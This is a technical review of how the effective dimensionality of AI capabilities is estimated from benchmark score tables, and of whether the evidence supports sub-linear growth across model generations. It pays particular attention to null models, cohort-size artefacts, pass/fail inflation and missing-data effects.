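# Growth of AI capability dimensions across model generations: the evidence for a sub-linear trend, the fits and their uncertainty

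## What a capability dimension is and what its growth would mean

Capability dimensionality is an estimate of the number of independent ways AI models differ in ability. Researchers compute it from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at coding and general knowledge, a single ranking captures most of the differences between them, and the dimensionality is close to one. If some models code well but struggle with science while others do the reverse, a single ranking misses those differences, and the estimate is higher. The method comes from psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests, which goes back to Charles Spearman's observation in 1904 that people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others.

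There have now been enough generations of language models to ask whether the number of capability dimensions changes over time. It might grow as developers train models for separate purposes and the models come to differ in more ways, or shrink if every developer follows much the same recipe and all abilities rise together. A more specific hypothesis is that it grows, but each generation adds less than the one before. Published results disagree even about the direction, probably in part because researchers measure different things and call them all "dimension".

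### From a table of scores to a general factor

The data form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented example below has five models and a battery of three benchmarks, where a battery is a set of benchmarks analysed together.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 35 | 40 |
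| D | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 50 |

The correlation between two columns measures how closely their scores follow each other. We compute it by subtracting each column's average from its scores, dividing by the column's standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), multiplying each model's two results, and averaging the products. The correlation is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. In this table, the correlation is 0.9 between knowledge and mathematics, 0.8 between knowledge and coding, and 0.6 between mathematics and coding.

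Three benchmarks have three correlations between them, but six have fifteen and twelve have sixty-six. Principal component analysis condenses these correlations. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark, after the scaling just described. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as benchmarks. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the models along that direction. Because the scaling gives every benchmark a variance of one, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. For the invented table they are 2.54, 0.41 and 0.05, so the first component accounts for 85 per cent of the variance.

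A component also has a loading for each benchmark, which is that benchmark's weight in the component. The first component here has loadings of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, so a model's position along it is close to a plain average of its three scaled scores. A component is called a general factor when every benchmark loads positively on it and it accounts for most of the differences between models, as this one does.

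Real scores look much the same. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with scores on all of MMLU (broad academic knowledge), GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance, and the five benchmarks' loadings on it were between 0.44 and 0.46. In batteries of human mental tests, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent. The second component explained under 7 per cent, and GSM8K and HumanEval had loadings of opposite sign to MATH and GPQA Diamond.

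The arithmetic alone does not show that a general factor corresponds to something inside the models, such as a shared reasoning ability. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of text and that later models do better than early ones at everything, which would produce positive correlations whatever happened inside the models. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still held 77 per cent of the variance, so the passage of time explains only part of the factor.

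### Effective dimensionality

The share of the first component leaves out how the rest of the variance divides among the others. Effective dimensionality, written d_eff, takes in every eigenvalue:

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues and k is the number of benchmarks. Physicists know the formula as the participation ratio and use it to count the active modes of a disordered material; neuroscientists apply it to recordings of many neurons. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, believe that they were the first to apply it to AI benchmarks. If a single eigenvalue holds everything, the top and the bottom of the fraction are both k², and d_eff is 1. If all the eigenvalues equal one, the top is k² and the bottom is k, so d_eff is k. The invented table gives 9 / 6.62, or 1.36. Krakauer's five benchmarks give 1.23.

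For correlations there is a shortcut that needs no eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are k ones. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of the squares of all its entries: k ones from the diagonal, plus k(k − 1) squared correlations from everywhere else. Write q for the average of those squared correlations. Then

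d_eff = k² / (k + k(k − 1)q) = k / (1 + (k − 1)q).

The formula above is an exact identity. The neuroscience paper *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* gives a more general form, with an extra term for unequal variances that vanishes when every variance is one. So on a fixed battery of benchmarks, d_eff rises exactly when the average squared correlation between benchmarks falls.

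If six benchmarks all correlate at 0.8, the squared correlation q is 0.64, and d_eff = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.64) = 6 / 4.2, about 1.43. If they correlate at 0.4 instead, q is 0.16 and d_eff = 6 / 1.8, about 3.33. Halving the correlations more than doubles the dimensionality because the formula squares them. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports a d_eff of 1.78 for 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Six benchmarks that all correlated at about 0.69 would give the same value.

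As the number of benchmarks k grows with q fixed, d_eff approaches 1/q, so even a thousand benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 give a d_eff below 1.57. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* reports the same levelling-off in recordings from zebrafish and mice as the sample of neurons gets larger. To raise d_eff much, a new benchmark has to correlate weakly with the old ones. The sign of the correlation makes no difference. Two benchmarks that correlate at −1 give a d_eff of 1, just as two at +1 do, because a perfect trade-off is still a single axis.

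The value also depends on the formula. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* favors an index based on Shannon entropy, which gives small eigenvalues more weight. For the six benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, the entropy index is 2.05 instead of 1.43. Either formula is valid, but a comparison across generations has to use the same one throughout.

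### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI models have become more capable, they usually mean that the models score higher. Correlations don't measure the level of scores. Adding ten points to every cell of the invented table leaves d_eff at 1.36, because each column's average rises by the same amount. The models in a field could go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything while d_eff stayed at 1.

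Krakauer's data come close to this on a battery of four benchmarks (the five above without GPQA Diamond, which disturbs the pattern when added). As Krakauer added models in order of release, d_eff stayed between about 1.1 and 1.2, while scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise reports estimates of ability that rise with release date in four separate domains, while the easier benchmarks approach saturation, where the best models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them. These four trends show that the level of ability rose, but they are compatible with almost any dimensionality.

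d_eff measures how models differ within a cohort, the group of models whose scores go into one estimate. A single model has no d_eff, because one row of scores has no spread or correlation to compute. A different cohort will give a different value on the same benchmarks. Sha and Zhao found values from 1.49 to 2.20 in seven subsets of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It therefore makes no sense to say that GPT-5 has more dimensions than GPT-4, but it makes sense to say that the models of GPT-5's time differ from one another in more ways than those of GPT-4's time did. An ability that every model in a cohort gains to the same degree does not change d_eff, however important it is.

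A factor count is the whole number of axes that a statistical rule accepts as real. The Kaiser criterion accepts eigenvalues above one, on the reasoning that a component worth keeping should hold more variance than a single benchmark. Horn's parallel analysis shuffles the scores within each column many times, which destroys any link between the columns, and accepts only eigenvalues larger than the shuffled tables tend to produce. These counts can stay the same while d_eff changes. For example, six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 have one eigenvalue of 5 and five of 0.2. If they correlate at 0.4 instead, they have one eigenvalue of 3 and five of 0.6. The Kaiser count is one in both cases, but d_eff rises from 1.43 to 3.33.

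The gap can be much wider than that. Sha and Zhao analysed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, task by task and got a d_eff of about 29, but only eight or nine components passed a shuffling test. They describe their measure as an upper bound and "not a literal count of independent capabilities". (Both kinds of estimate also have biases of their own, which depend on the size and type of the data.)

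The ambient capability dimension, D, is the number of independent abilities that the models have, including those no benchmark measures. It is hard to estimate because scores can only reveal abilities that some benchmark tests. Wang tried three methods on data from 148 models and 12 benchmarks. The first extrapolated the decline of the eigenvalues to a cut-off near zero and gave 184, which exceeds 147, the most dimensions that 148 points can span. The second looked for the D that best predicted how often the top two models swap places when half of the benchmarks are hidden. It gave 6, the smallest value the method allowed. The third, parallel analysis, found two components, which is at best a lower bound. D seems too uncertain for anyone to follow its growth, but a study can realistically track d_eff or a factor count.

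None of these numbers is a count of named skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates models with six capability dimensions: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic skill (using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks). The six were chosen as areas in which developers can invest separately, and the paper does not assume that they are statistically independent. Separate labels can greatly overstate how independent skills are. Sha and Zhao found that the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, together give a d_eff of 1.1, although they range from biology to economics.

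### Generations and sub-linear growth

Describing growth requires putting the estimates in order, usually by model generation, but "generation" has no agreed definition. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* divides the calendar into evaluation periods and groups models by period. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) follows product numbers. It compares neighbouring members of a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and covers 26 such steps. Krakauer uses training method to define four epochs, the latest of which begins in September 2024 with models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

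The definition of a generation affects the shape of any trend. Krakauer's first epoch, early scaling, lasts four years. The epoch of very large single networks lasts thirteen months, and the next lasts about six months. If d_eff rose by the same amount from each epoch to the next, its growth would be accelerating in calendar time. With product numbers, the distortion depends on marketing. If a company starts releasing models twice as often while improving at the same rate, its gain per generation halves, and the step from 4.5 to 4.6 counts as much as the step from 4.1 to 5. A product line also supplies only one model per step, so an estimate of d_eff has to pool several companies' lines, whose numbers do not correspond.

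A later model can improve on an earlier one without gaining a new capability dimension. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses generation as a variable in a regression and separates reach (solving more of the tasks), efficiency (solving them with less output text) and reliability (solving them more consistently over repeated attempts). Only a gain in reach seems to suggest a new dimension, and even that may be progress along an existing one, as when a model solves harder problems of a familiar kind.

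Growth is sub-linear when each generation adds less than the one before. In an invented series, d_eff is 2.0, 3.0, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 over five generations. The steps are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, while linear growth with the same first step would give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Sub-linear growth need not level off. This series follows d = 2 + 1.44 ln(g), where g is the generation number and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of g adds one dimension, giving 3 at the second generation, 4 at the fourth and 5 at the eighth. An equation of the form d = a + b ln(g) is called a log-linear fit because it is a straight line when g is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Other curves, including some with a ceiling, would fit the same five points about as well.

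Some slowing is also built into the measure. Because d_eff cannot exceed k, it cannot rise above 6 on a fixed set of six benchmarks, regardless of how the models change.

### Why forecasters and evaluators care

Forecasting AI capabilities is much easier if they have few dimensions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability number and finds that these numbers predict benchmark scores well. If abilities rise together, a forecast of this index is also a forecast of nearly all of them. The paper acknowledges that one number doesn't capture everything, and cites an analysis by Burnham, on essentially the same data, in which a second principal component represented strong coding along with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness", after the Anthropic models that often have this profile. If more components like this appeared, the index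 could keep rising smoothly while becoming a worse guide to specific abilities such as coding or vision.

As D grows, a fixed set of tests may cover a shrinking share of what models can do. Wang shows that if the benchmarks point in directions unrelated to the main axes of ability, they capture on average d_eff / D of the variation in ability. A set of tests with a d_eff of 3 captures 30 per cent when D is 10 and 15 per cent when D is 20, so coverage can halve while the tests and their d_eff stay the same. Wang defends the assumption of unrelated directions on the ground that designers cannot see the axes in advance, but designers do aim at abilities they think important, and may well hit the larger axes more often than chance would. A worse problem is that D is unknown. For the 12 benchmarks, which had a d_eff of 4.80, Wang's lowest and highest estimates of D give captured shares of 80 per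 cent and less than 3 per cent, so the formula is better evidence that coverage shrinks as D grows than of how much it shrinks.

Some capabilities may also become more correlated at the same time as others diverge. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a repeating sequence in which scores on older benchmarks become correlated and newer benchmarks reveal new differences between models. The top five coding models in its data were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but their reasoning scores spanned 9.1 points. A study that uses a fixed set of benchmarks could therefore find fewer dimensions over the same months in which a study that adds each new benchmark finds more, and both could have calculated correctly.

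## What null models and theory say an estimate can show

d_eff can rise or fall even when the models' abilities have not changed, because it also depends on how many benchmarks and models the score matrix contains, how finely the benchmarks grade answers, and how the researcher fills in missing scores. Researchers can estimate the size of some of these effects with a null model, which gives the value the estimator would return for scores that contain no structure. A trend across generations is evidence about the models only to the extent that it differs from the trend these effects would produce on their own.

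### Two ceilings

The number of benchmarks, k, is an upper limit on d_eff. So is the number of models minus one, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. A cohort of two models therefore has a d_eff of exactly 1 on any battery, and a cohort of three has a d_eff of at most 2.

The first ceiling means that growth on a fixed battery must eventually flatten, but it need not slow from the start. Suppose every pair of six benchmarks correlates at 0.8 in the first generation, and the correlation falls by 0.2 in each later one. The identity d_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)q), where k is the number of benchmarks and q is the average squared correlation, then gives 1.43, 2.14, 3.33, 5.00 and 6.00 over five generations. The increases are 0.71, 1.19, 1.67 and 1.00, so growth speeds up until it nears the ceiling. The Open LLM Leaderboard, with a d_eff of 1.78 out of a possible 6, is far below its ceiling,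 so a slowdown there would need another explanation.

The second ceiling matters in small cohorts, which are common when researchers divide a short list of well-known models by date. Krakauer's 19 models, for example, are split into four epochs, with an average of fewer than five models in each.

### What chance alone produces

Even if benchmarks had nothing to do with one another, a finite cohort would show some correlation between them by chance, and d_eff would come out below its ceiling. Sha and Zhao give a formula for this no-structure baseline. For a table of T test items and N models filled in at random, it is

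d_eff = TN / (T + N).

SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the software-repair tasks, has 500 tasks and results for 134 AI agents, so the baseline is 105.7. The observed value is 7.9, or 7.5 per cent of that. Across the 22 benchmarks in the study, the formula agrees to within 10 per cent with simulations that shuffle the real scores. The ratio of observed to baseline has a median of 0.21. It is lowest, at 0.015, for a test of whether models call software functions correctly, and highest, at 0.81, for a reasoning test called MuSR. (MuSR enters the analysis as only three scores, so it had little room to fall below its baseline of 2.95.)

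All 22 observed values are below the baseline, which is good evidence that models differ in a structured way. But structure lowers d_eff, so a high value alone doesn't show whether the models have many independent abilities or the scores are mostly noise.

For correlations among a handful of benchmarks, the baseline follows from the same identity as before. Take two unrelated benchmarks and n models, and shuffle one of the columns. Over all possible orders the correlation averages zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Putting that in place of q gives

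d_eff ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)/(n − 1)) = k(n − 1) / (n + k − 2).

The true average is slightly higher, because d_eff gains more from an unusually low q than it loses from an equally high one. For a battery of four benchmarks the formula gives:

| Models in the cohort | Ceiling | d_eff with no structure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.88 |

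If four successive generations contained 3, 4, 7 and 8 models, d_eff computed from random numbers would rise by three quarters, from 1.6 to 2.8. Anyone who estimates d_eff by release period with cohorts of this size therefore has to compare each value with the random baseline for the same number of models.

The effect is smaller for real benchmarks because they correlate. For normally distributed scores with a true correlation of ρ, chance changes the expected squared correlation by roughly (1 − ρ²)(1 − 2ρ²)/n. This change is positive for weak correlations, zero at about 0.71, and slightly negative above that. Small cohorts therefore understate d_eff mainly when the benchmarks are weakly correlated. When one general factor dominates, the average error is small, though the estimate from a single small cohort can still be far from the average.

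Wang reports a d_eff of 4.74 for the 19 top-scoring models on seven tasks from LiveBench, a mixed suite covering coding, language and instruction-following. The no-structure formula gives 5.25 for a table of this shape, and none of the eigenvalues is larger than random tables tend to produce, so the estimate is not evidence of nearly five dimensions. The 95 per cent interval, from 3.10 to 4.60, does not contain the estimate. Wang attributes this to small-sample inflation, but the interval itself may be wrong. Bootstrapping draws 19 models with replacement, so each sample typically includes only about 12 different ones. The repeated models strengthen chance correlations and pull d_eff down.

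### Shuffled columns and split halves

A permutation test, the shuffling method behind parallel analysis, applies the same idea to each component separately. In Sha and Zhao's test of BigCodeBench, the first eigenvalue was 12 times the threshold from the shuffled tables. The eighth was only 1.03 times the threshold, so that component is a borderline case among the eight or nine accepted.

Sha and Zhao also split the models into random halves 50 times and checked whether the same components appeared in both halves. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second fairly well, at 0.69. From the third onwards, the correlation was below 0.5. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, but these correlations support two at most. They seem to include the third because of a separate result, that three components reproduce the full ranking of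 the models almost exactly.

The split-half count is probably more relevant to growth than the d_eff of 29 or the number of components that pass the shuffling test. Each generation consists of different models, and a component that disappears when half the models change can't be tracked from one generation to the next.

The Kaiser criterion, which keeps components with eigenvalues above one, does not correct for chance. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average exactly one, so the largest exceeds one in practically any sample, even one made of random numbers. On BigCodeBench the criterion keeps 43 components and parallel analysis keeps nine. On SWE-bench Verified the counts are 27 and four.

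Better rules have a different weakness. They can detect weaker components when there are more models. Wang uses a result from random matrix theory that a real component stands out from the noise only if its true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(k/n), where k is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. With 12 benchmarks, that threshold is 2.0 for 12 models, 1.5 for 48 and 1.2 for 300. If a cohort grew from 48 models to 300, a component with a true eigenvalue of 1.4 would become detectable, and the factor count would rise by one with no change in the underlying structure.

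A stable d_eff does not guarantee a matching number of real axes either. In Wang's data, 295 models on 12 benchmarks have a d_eff of 2.11. The d_eff of random halves of the cohort differs by only 0.12 on average, so the estimate is quite precise. Yet only one eigenvalue passes the permutation test. The d_eff is about two because there is one large component and many small ones that each add a little.

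### Pass/fail marking and coarse scores

Many benchmarks mark each task as passed or failed, which inflates d_eff. Suppose 100 models differ in a single ability, and the best 50 pass one task while the best 10 pass a harder one. Both tasks measure the same ability, but the correlation between their columns is only 0.33, because 40 models pass the first and fail the second.

d_eff is 2.5 when there are many such tasks and models, and difficulties are spread evenly from tasks that every model passes to tasks that none passes. This holds for Sha and Zhao's method, which subtracts each task's average but does not divide by its standard deviation. An item-level value between two and three is therefore compatible with one ability.

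To measure the inflation, Sha and Zhao simulated pass/fail results for 100 models and 500 tasks with between one and 20 underlying abilities. The estimates were 1.5 to 8 times too high, and the error was worst when there were few abilities. On the real benchmarks, they computed tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two continuous abilities would correlate if each task were a cut-off on one of them. Using these correlations roughly halved the estimates, from 28.9 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. In the simulations, the order of the estimates was almost perfectly preserved, so d_eff is still useful for comparing the breadth of two benchmarks. It is less useful for measuring growth, because the inflation can change as models improve and pass rates shift, so it doesn't cancel out as a constant factor would.

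The same thing happens when researchers convert finer scores to pass or fail. In Sha and Zhao's analysis, the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have a d_eff of 1.66 with percentage scores, 2.65 if a score above 30 per cent counts as a pass, and 2.96 if the cut-off is 40 per cent. The models are the same in all three cases, so the conversion alone raises the estimate by more than most proposed generational effects would require.

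Averaging tasks into categories can also raise or lower the estimated number of dimensions. For the function-calling test, the second component holds 26 per cent of the variance when the columns are categories and 5 per cent when they are single items. Sha and Zhao take this as a warning that coarse scores make a benchmark look broader than it is. In their MMLU-Pro figures, however, d_eff is lower for the 14 subject categories (1.1) than for the individual questions (6.8). Averaging removes the noise of single questions, which lowers d_eff, but it also gives a small, unusual category the same weight as a large one, which can raise it.

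The estimate also depends on which averages are subtracted. BigCodeBench has a d_eff of 28.9 after subtracting each task's average, 4.4 after subtracting each model's average, and 62.3 after subtracting both. Subtracting the model averages removes most of the general factor, so 4.4 and 62.3 describe the remaining variation.

Missing scores also create false dimensions. Wang's broadest data set, from the research group Epoch AI, has 31 benchmarks and 49 models and gives a d_eff of 7.12. Its largest complete block covers only 32 models and four benchmarks, so Wang filled the gaps with averages and treats the result as indicative. Filling gaps this way weakens correlations. If each benchmark has scores for a random 80 per cent of the models, every correlation shrinks to about 80 per cent of its true value. Six benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 then appear to correlate at 0.64, which raises d_eff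 from 1.43 to 1.97. New benchmarks tend to have more gaps than old ones, so this error could easily grow over time.

### How a growing cohort imitates growth

Later generations often contain more models than earlier ones, simply because more companies release them. Sha and Zhao measured what this does by drawing cohorts of different sizes from the same table and fitting the curve

ED(n) = ED_inf × n / (n + n_half),

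where ED is their name for d_eff, ED_inf is the value it approaches in a very large cohort, and n_half is the number of models at which it reaches half of that. For SWE-bench Verified they found an ED_inf of 8.4 and an n_half of 7. A cohort of five models then gives 8.4 × 5/12, or 3.5. For BigCodeBench the values are 35.4 and 35.

| Models in the cohort | SWE-bench Verified | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
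| 5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 18.9 |

If each row were a generation, SWE-bench Verified would show steps of 1.4, 1.3 and 0.9, which looks like clear sub-linear growth, even though the models would be random draws from one unchanging population. BigCodeBench would show steps of 3.4, 5.0 and 6.0, which looks like acceleration. Each doubling of the cohort adds more than the last until the cohort passes n_half, and less after that.

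When cohorts grow by a fixed number of models, the curve slows from the beginning. Cohorts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 models on SWE-bench Verified give dimension estimates of 4.9, 6.2, 6.8 and 7.1. A log-linear fit to these four values, d = 5.0 + 1.6 ln(g), accounts for 99 per cent of their variance, against 92 per cent for a straight line. A researcher who saw only this series could mistake it for evidence that capability dimensions grow logarithmically, although sampling alone produces the pattern.

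The shape of the curve has a general explanation. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the estimate from a finite table follows approximately

1/d_estimated = 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/d_true,

provided that all three quantities are large. If the true dimensionality has no limit, the last term vanishes and the formula turns into the baseline TN/(T + N). If the number of test items is very large instead, it turns into the saturation curve, with n_half equal to ED_inf. Sha and Zhao fitted the two parameters separately and got nearly equal values both times, 7 and 8.4 for one benchmark and 35 and 35.4 for the other. The agreement suggests that their curves mostly describe how sampling works, and that little about them is peculiar to AI models.

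The saturation curve reaches 90 per cent of its final value at nine times n_half, which is 63 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 315 models for BigCodeBench, about twice as many as the BigCodeBench data contain. The cohort-size artefact is much weaker on batteries where one factor dominates. Wang drew smaller cohorts from the 295 models scored on 12 benchmarks and found a d_eff of 2.07 with 50 models, 2.10 with 100 and 2.11 with all 295. Cohort size could not explain a rise from 2 to 3 on such a battery with at least 50 models in every generation, but it could explain a rise from 5 to 7 on item-level data with a few dozen models.

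Cohort size does not explain every jump in d_eff either. Sha and Zhao have two item-level tables for MMLU-Pro, one with 47 models and a d_eff of 6.8, the other with 118 models and a d_eff of 20.8. They consider the difference consistent with saturation. But on their curve d_eff can never grow by a larger factor than the cohort does. The cohort grew by a factor of 2.5, so d_eff could have reached at most 17.1. The rest of the increase must have another cause, such as a different mix of models or different test conditions, since the two tables come from different sources.

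The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts of equal size. Sha and Zhao did this for six benchmarks with item-level results, repeatedly drawing 300 tasks and 50 models from each. The estimate for BigCodeBench fell from 28.9 to 19.7 and that for SWE-bench Verified from 7.9 to 7.5, while the estimate for the function-calling test stayed at 1.5. The order of the benchmarks did not change, but the gap between the first two shrank by more than 40 per cent.

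Chun and colleagues offer a correction that uses all the data. The numerator and denominator of d_eff are both averages of products of scores, and some of those products include the same model or the same column twice. These repeats cause most of the bias, so the corrected estimator leaves them out. In tests on brain recordings and on the internal activity of a language model, its estimates did not change with sample size. The estimator needs at least four models and assumes that the cohort is a random sample of some larger population. A list of released models is hardly a random sample, because many are variants of one another. In a cohort of 148 models, Wang found that keeping only the best model from each of 96 families lowered d_eff from 4.80 to 4.33.

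### What a battery sees and what models can do

Even a perfect estimate of d_eff would describe only the abilities that the battery tests, and only in the models evaluated. The ambient capability dimension, D, also covers abilities that no benchmark tests. Wang's three estimates of D from 12 benchmarks were 184, 6 and 2. The reasons for this spread also determine whether anyone could detect growth in D.

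Wang gets the figure of 184 dimensions by fitting a power law to the eigenvalues and extending the curve until it drops below 0.001. The eigenvalues decline roughly as 1/i^1.4, where i is the rank. There are only 12 of them, so nearly all of the curve is extrapolation. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and with this exponent, making it ten times smaller multiplies the estimate by about 5.2. A cut-off of 0.01 would have given about 36 dimensions, and 0.0001 about 950.

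The figure of 6 comes from how often the top two models swap places when some benchmarks are hidden. D can be estimated from this rate because, in Wang's model, more hidden dimensions mean more swaps. But the predicted rate rises only slightly, from 47.6 per cent for ten dimensions to 49.4 per cent for a hundred, so a change of two percentage points in the data would be enough to move the estimate from ten to a hundred. The observed rate ranges from 30 to 50 per cent, depending on how many benchmarks remain visible. The best fit is also at the edge of the allowed range, which usually means that the model does not fit well anywhere in that range.

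The swap rate also depends on how evenly models' abilities vary across directions. In simulations, it was 79 per cent when models varied equally in every direction and 29 per cent when they varied as the real scores do.

Parallel analysis gave 2, which Wang's quoted range of 6 to 184 leaves out. This is the most defensible lower bound of the three, since each component that stands out from the noise should correspond to at least one real dimension. There is no comparable upper bound. Wang states that D is at most n − 1 but writes in the proof that it "could be much larger (even infinite)", so n − 1 limits only how many dimensions n models can reveal.

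This uncertainty makes it hard to show that D has grown. The estimates range from 6 to 184, a factor of about 30, so if a later generation had an equally wide range, D would have to grow about thirtyfold before the two ranges stopped overlapping. Using the same method for both generations would help only a little. If the exponent of the power law fell from 1.4 to 1.3 and the curve started at the same height, the estimate would rise from 184 to about 275, but a fit to 12 points can't reliably detect so small a change in the exponent.

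Estimates of D would tend to increase as the field collects more results, even if D were constant, because more benchmarks leave room for more detectable components and more models raise the n − 1 limit. A measured rise in d_eff would not show that D had increased, because models can come to differ more along existing axes. If every model gained an ability that no benchmark tests, D would increase by one but the score matrix would not change.

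## Frontier models grouped by release period

The most direct way to look for growth is to group models by release date and calculate d_eff for each group on the same battery. Krakauer did this for well-known models released from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that their capabilities have been spreading into new dimensions since 2024. The estimates rise after early 2024, but they come from groups of three to eight models. Only one comparison uses groups of equal size, and the length of the periods may explain part of its result.

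### The data and the four periods

Krakauer's score matrix covers 39 models from seven organisations on 14 benchmarks. Most scores come from the developers' own technical reports and model cards, so test conditions vary between models. Krakauer reports that 42 per cent of the cells are filled, but also reports 246 scores for 546 cells, which is 45 per cent. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not exist yet, and developers have often stopped reporting old benchmarks for new models.

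Only 22 models have scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and 19 of them also have a score on GPQA Diamond. Scores are missing most often for recent models. The matrix has at least a dozen models released after September 2024, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only four models from the last period have all four scores.

The periods below are Krakauer's four epochs, with shorthand names. "Competition" refers to the months when several laboratories caught up with the leaders and when mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input, became common.

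| Period | Dates | Models | First component's share | Average correlation | Second eigenvalue, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Feb 2019 – Feb 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Large-model | Mar 2023 – Mar 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Competition | Apr – Sep 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | from Sep 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 | 1.88 |

The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the general factor's share of the variance, which rises to 92 per cent and then falls to 64 per cent. Krakauer also notes that the second eigenvalue is above one in the early and reasoning periods, which would count as a second factor under the Kaiser criterion.

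However, the printed second eigenvalues are too large. Under Krakauer's definition, the scores are scaled using a standard deviation that divides by the number of models, n, but the correlations are computed by dividing by n − 1. This mismatch multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), which hardly matters for a hundred models but adds 50 per cent for three. The appendix of the same paper confirms the error, because it prints the corrected values, 0.24 and 0.42, where the main table has 0.28 and 0.49. The same correction lowers the early period's second eigenvalue to 0.83, which is below one, and the reasoning period's to 1.41.

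Even a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable for four models. Their scores span at most three dimensions, so the three eigenvalues that can differ from zero must average 1.33. Krakauer did not run parallel analysis on this cohort because it is too small. In the larger cohorts, the threshold that shuffled scores exceed 5 per cent of the time is 1.30 for 22 models, 1.48 for eight and 1.51 for seven. It rises as the cohort shrinks, so 1.41 would almost certainly fail the test.

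### Effective dimensionality in each period

Krakauer does not print d_eff for these four cohorts, but we can calculate it from the table as 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variance. The early period has three models and therefore only two components, with shares of 0.79 and 0.21, so d_eff is 1 / (0.624 + 0.044), or 1.50. For the other periods, we get the second share from the printed second eigenvalue, and the remaining variance is too small to change d_eff much. The inflation of the eigenvalues does not affect the shares if we divide each eigenvalue by the equally inflated total. Rounding in the printed figures leaves an uncertainty of about 0.01.

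| Period | Models | d_eff | d_eff with no structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1.50 | 1.6 |
| Large-model | 8 | 1.18 | 2.8 |
| Competition | 7 | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 1.87 | 2.0 |

The series falls before it rises, so it does not show steady growth, sub-linear or otherwise. Without the early period, the two remaining steps are 0.34 and 0.35, which show no slowing.

The first and last values are also close to what random numbers would give. If the scores of three models were random and normally distributed, the first component would explain at least 79 per cent of the variance in about one table in four. The early models do seem to share a general factor, because only about 3 per cent of random tables would have an average correlation as high as 0.72. But d_eff ignores the sign of the correlations, and the sign is the main evidence of structure in such a small cohort.

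Several benchmarks in the matrix also became saturated during the reasoning period, which by Krakauer's definition means that the best models scored above 90 per cent. When all the models in a cohort score in the nineties, the correlations depend on differences of a point or two, which can come from the wording of the prompt or a few faulty questions. Such noise would lower the correlations and raise d_eff without any new ability. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the value of 1.87, but these four benchmarks are poorly suited to finding differences between the models of 2025.

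### From the large-model period to the competition period

The best evidence for growth is the comparison between the two middle periods on five benchmarks, with GPQA Diamond added. Each cohort has seven models, so cohort size cannot explain the difference. The first component's share of variance falls from 92 to 77 per cent, and Krakauer reports that d_eff rises from 1.19 to 1.62. Both d_eff values are far below the no-structure baseline of 3.0. In both periods the first component passes parallel analysis and the second does not, so the factor count stays at one.

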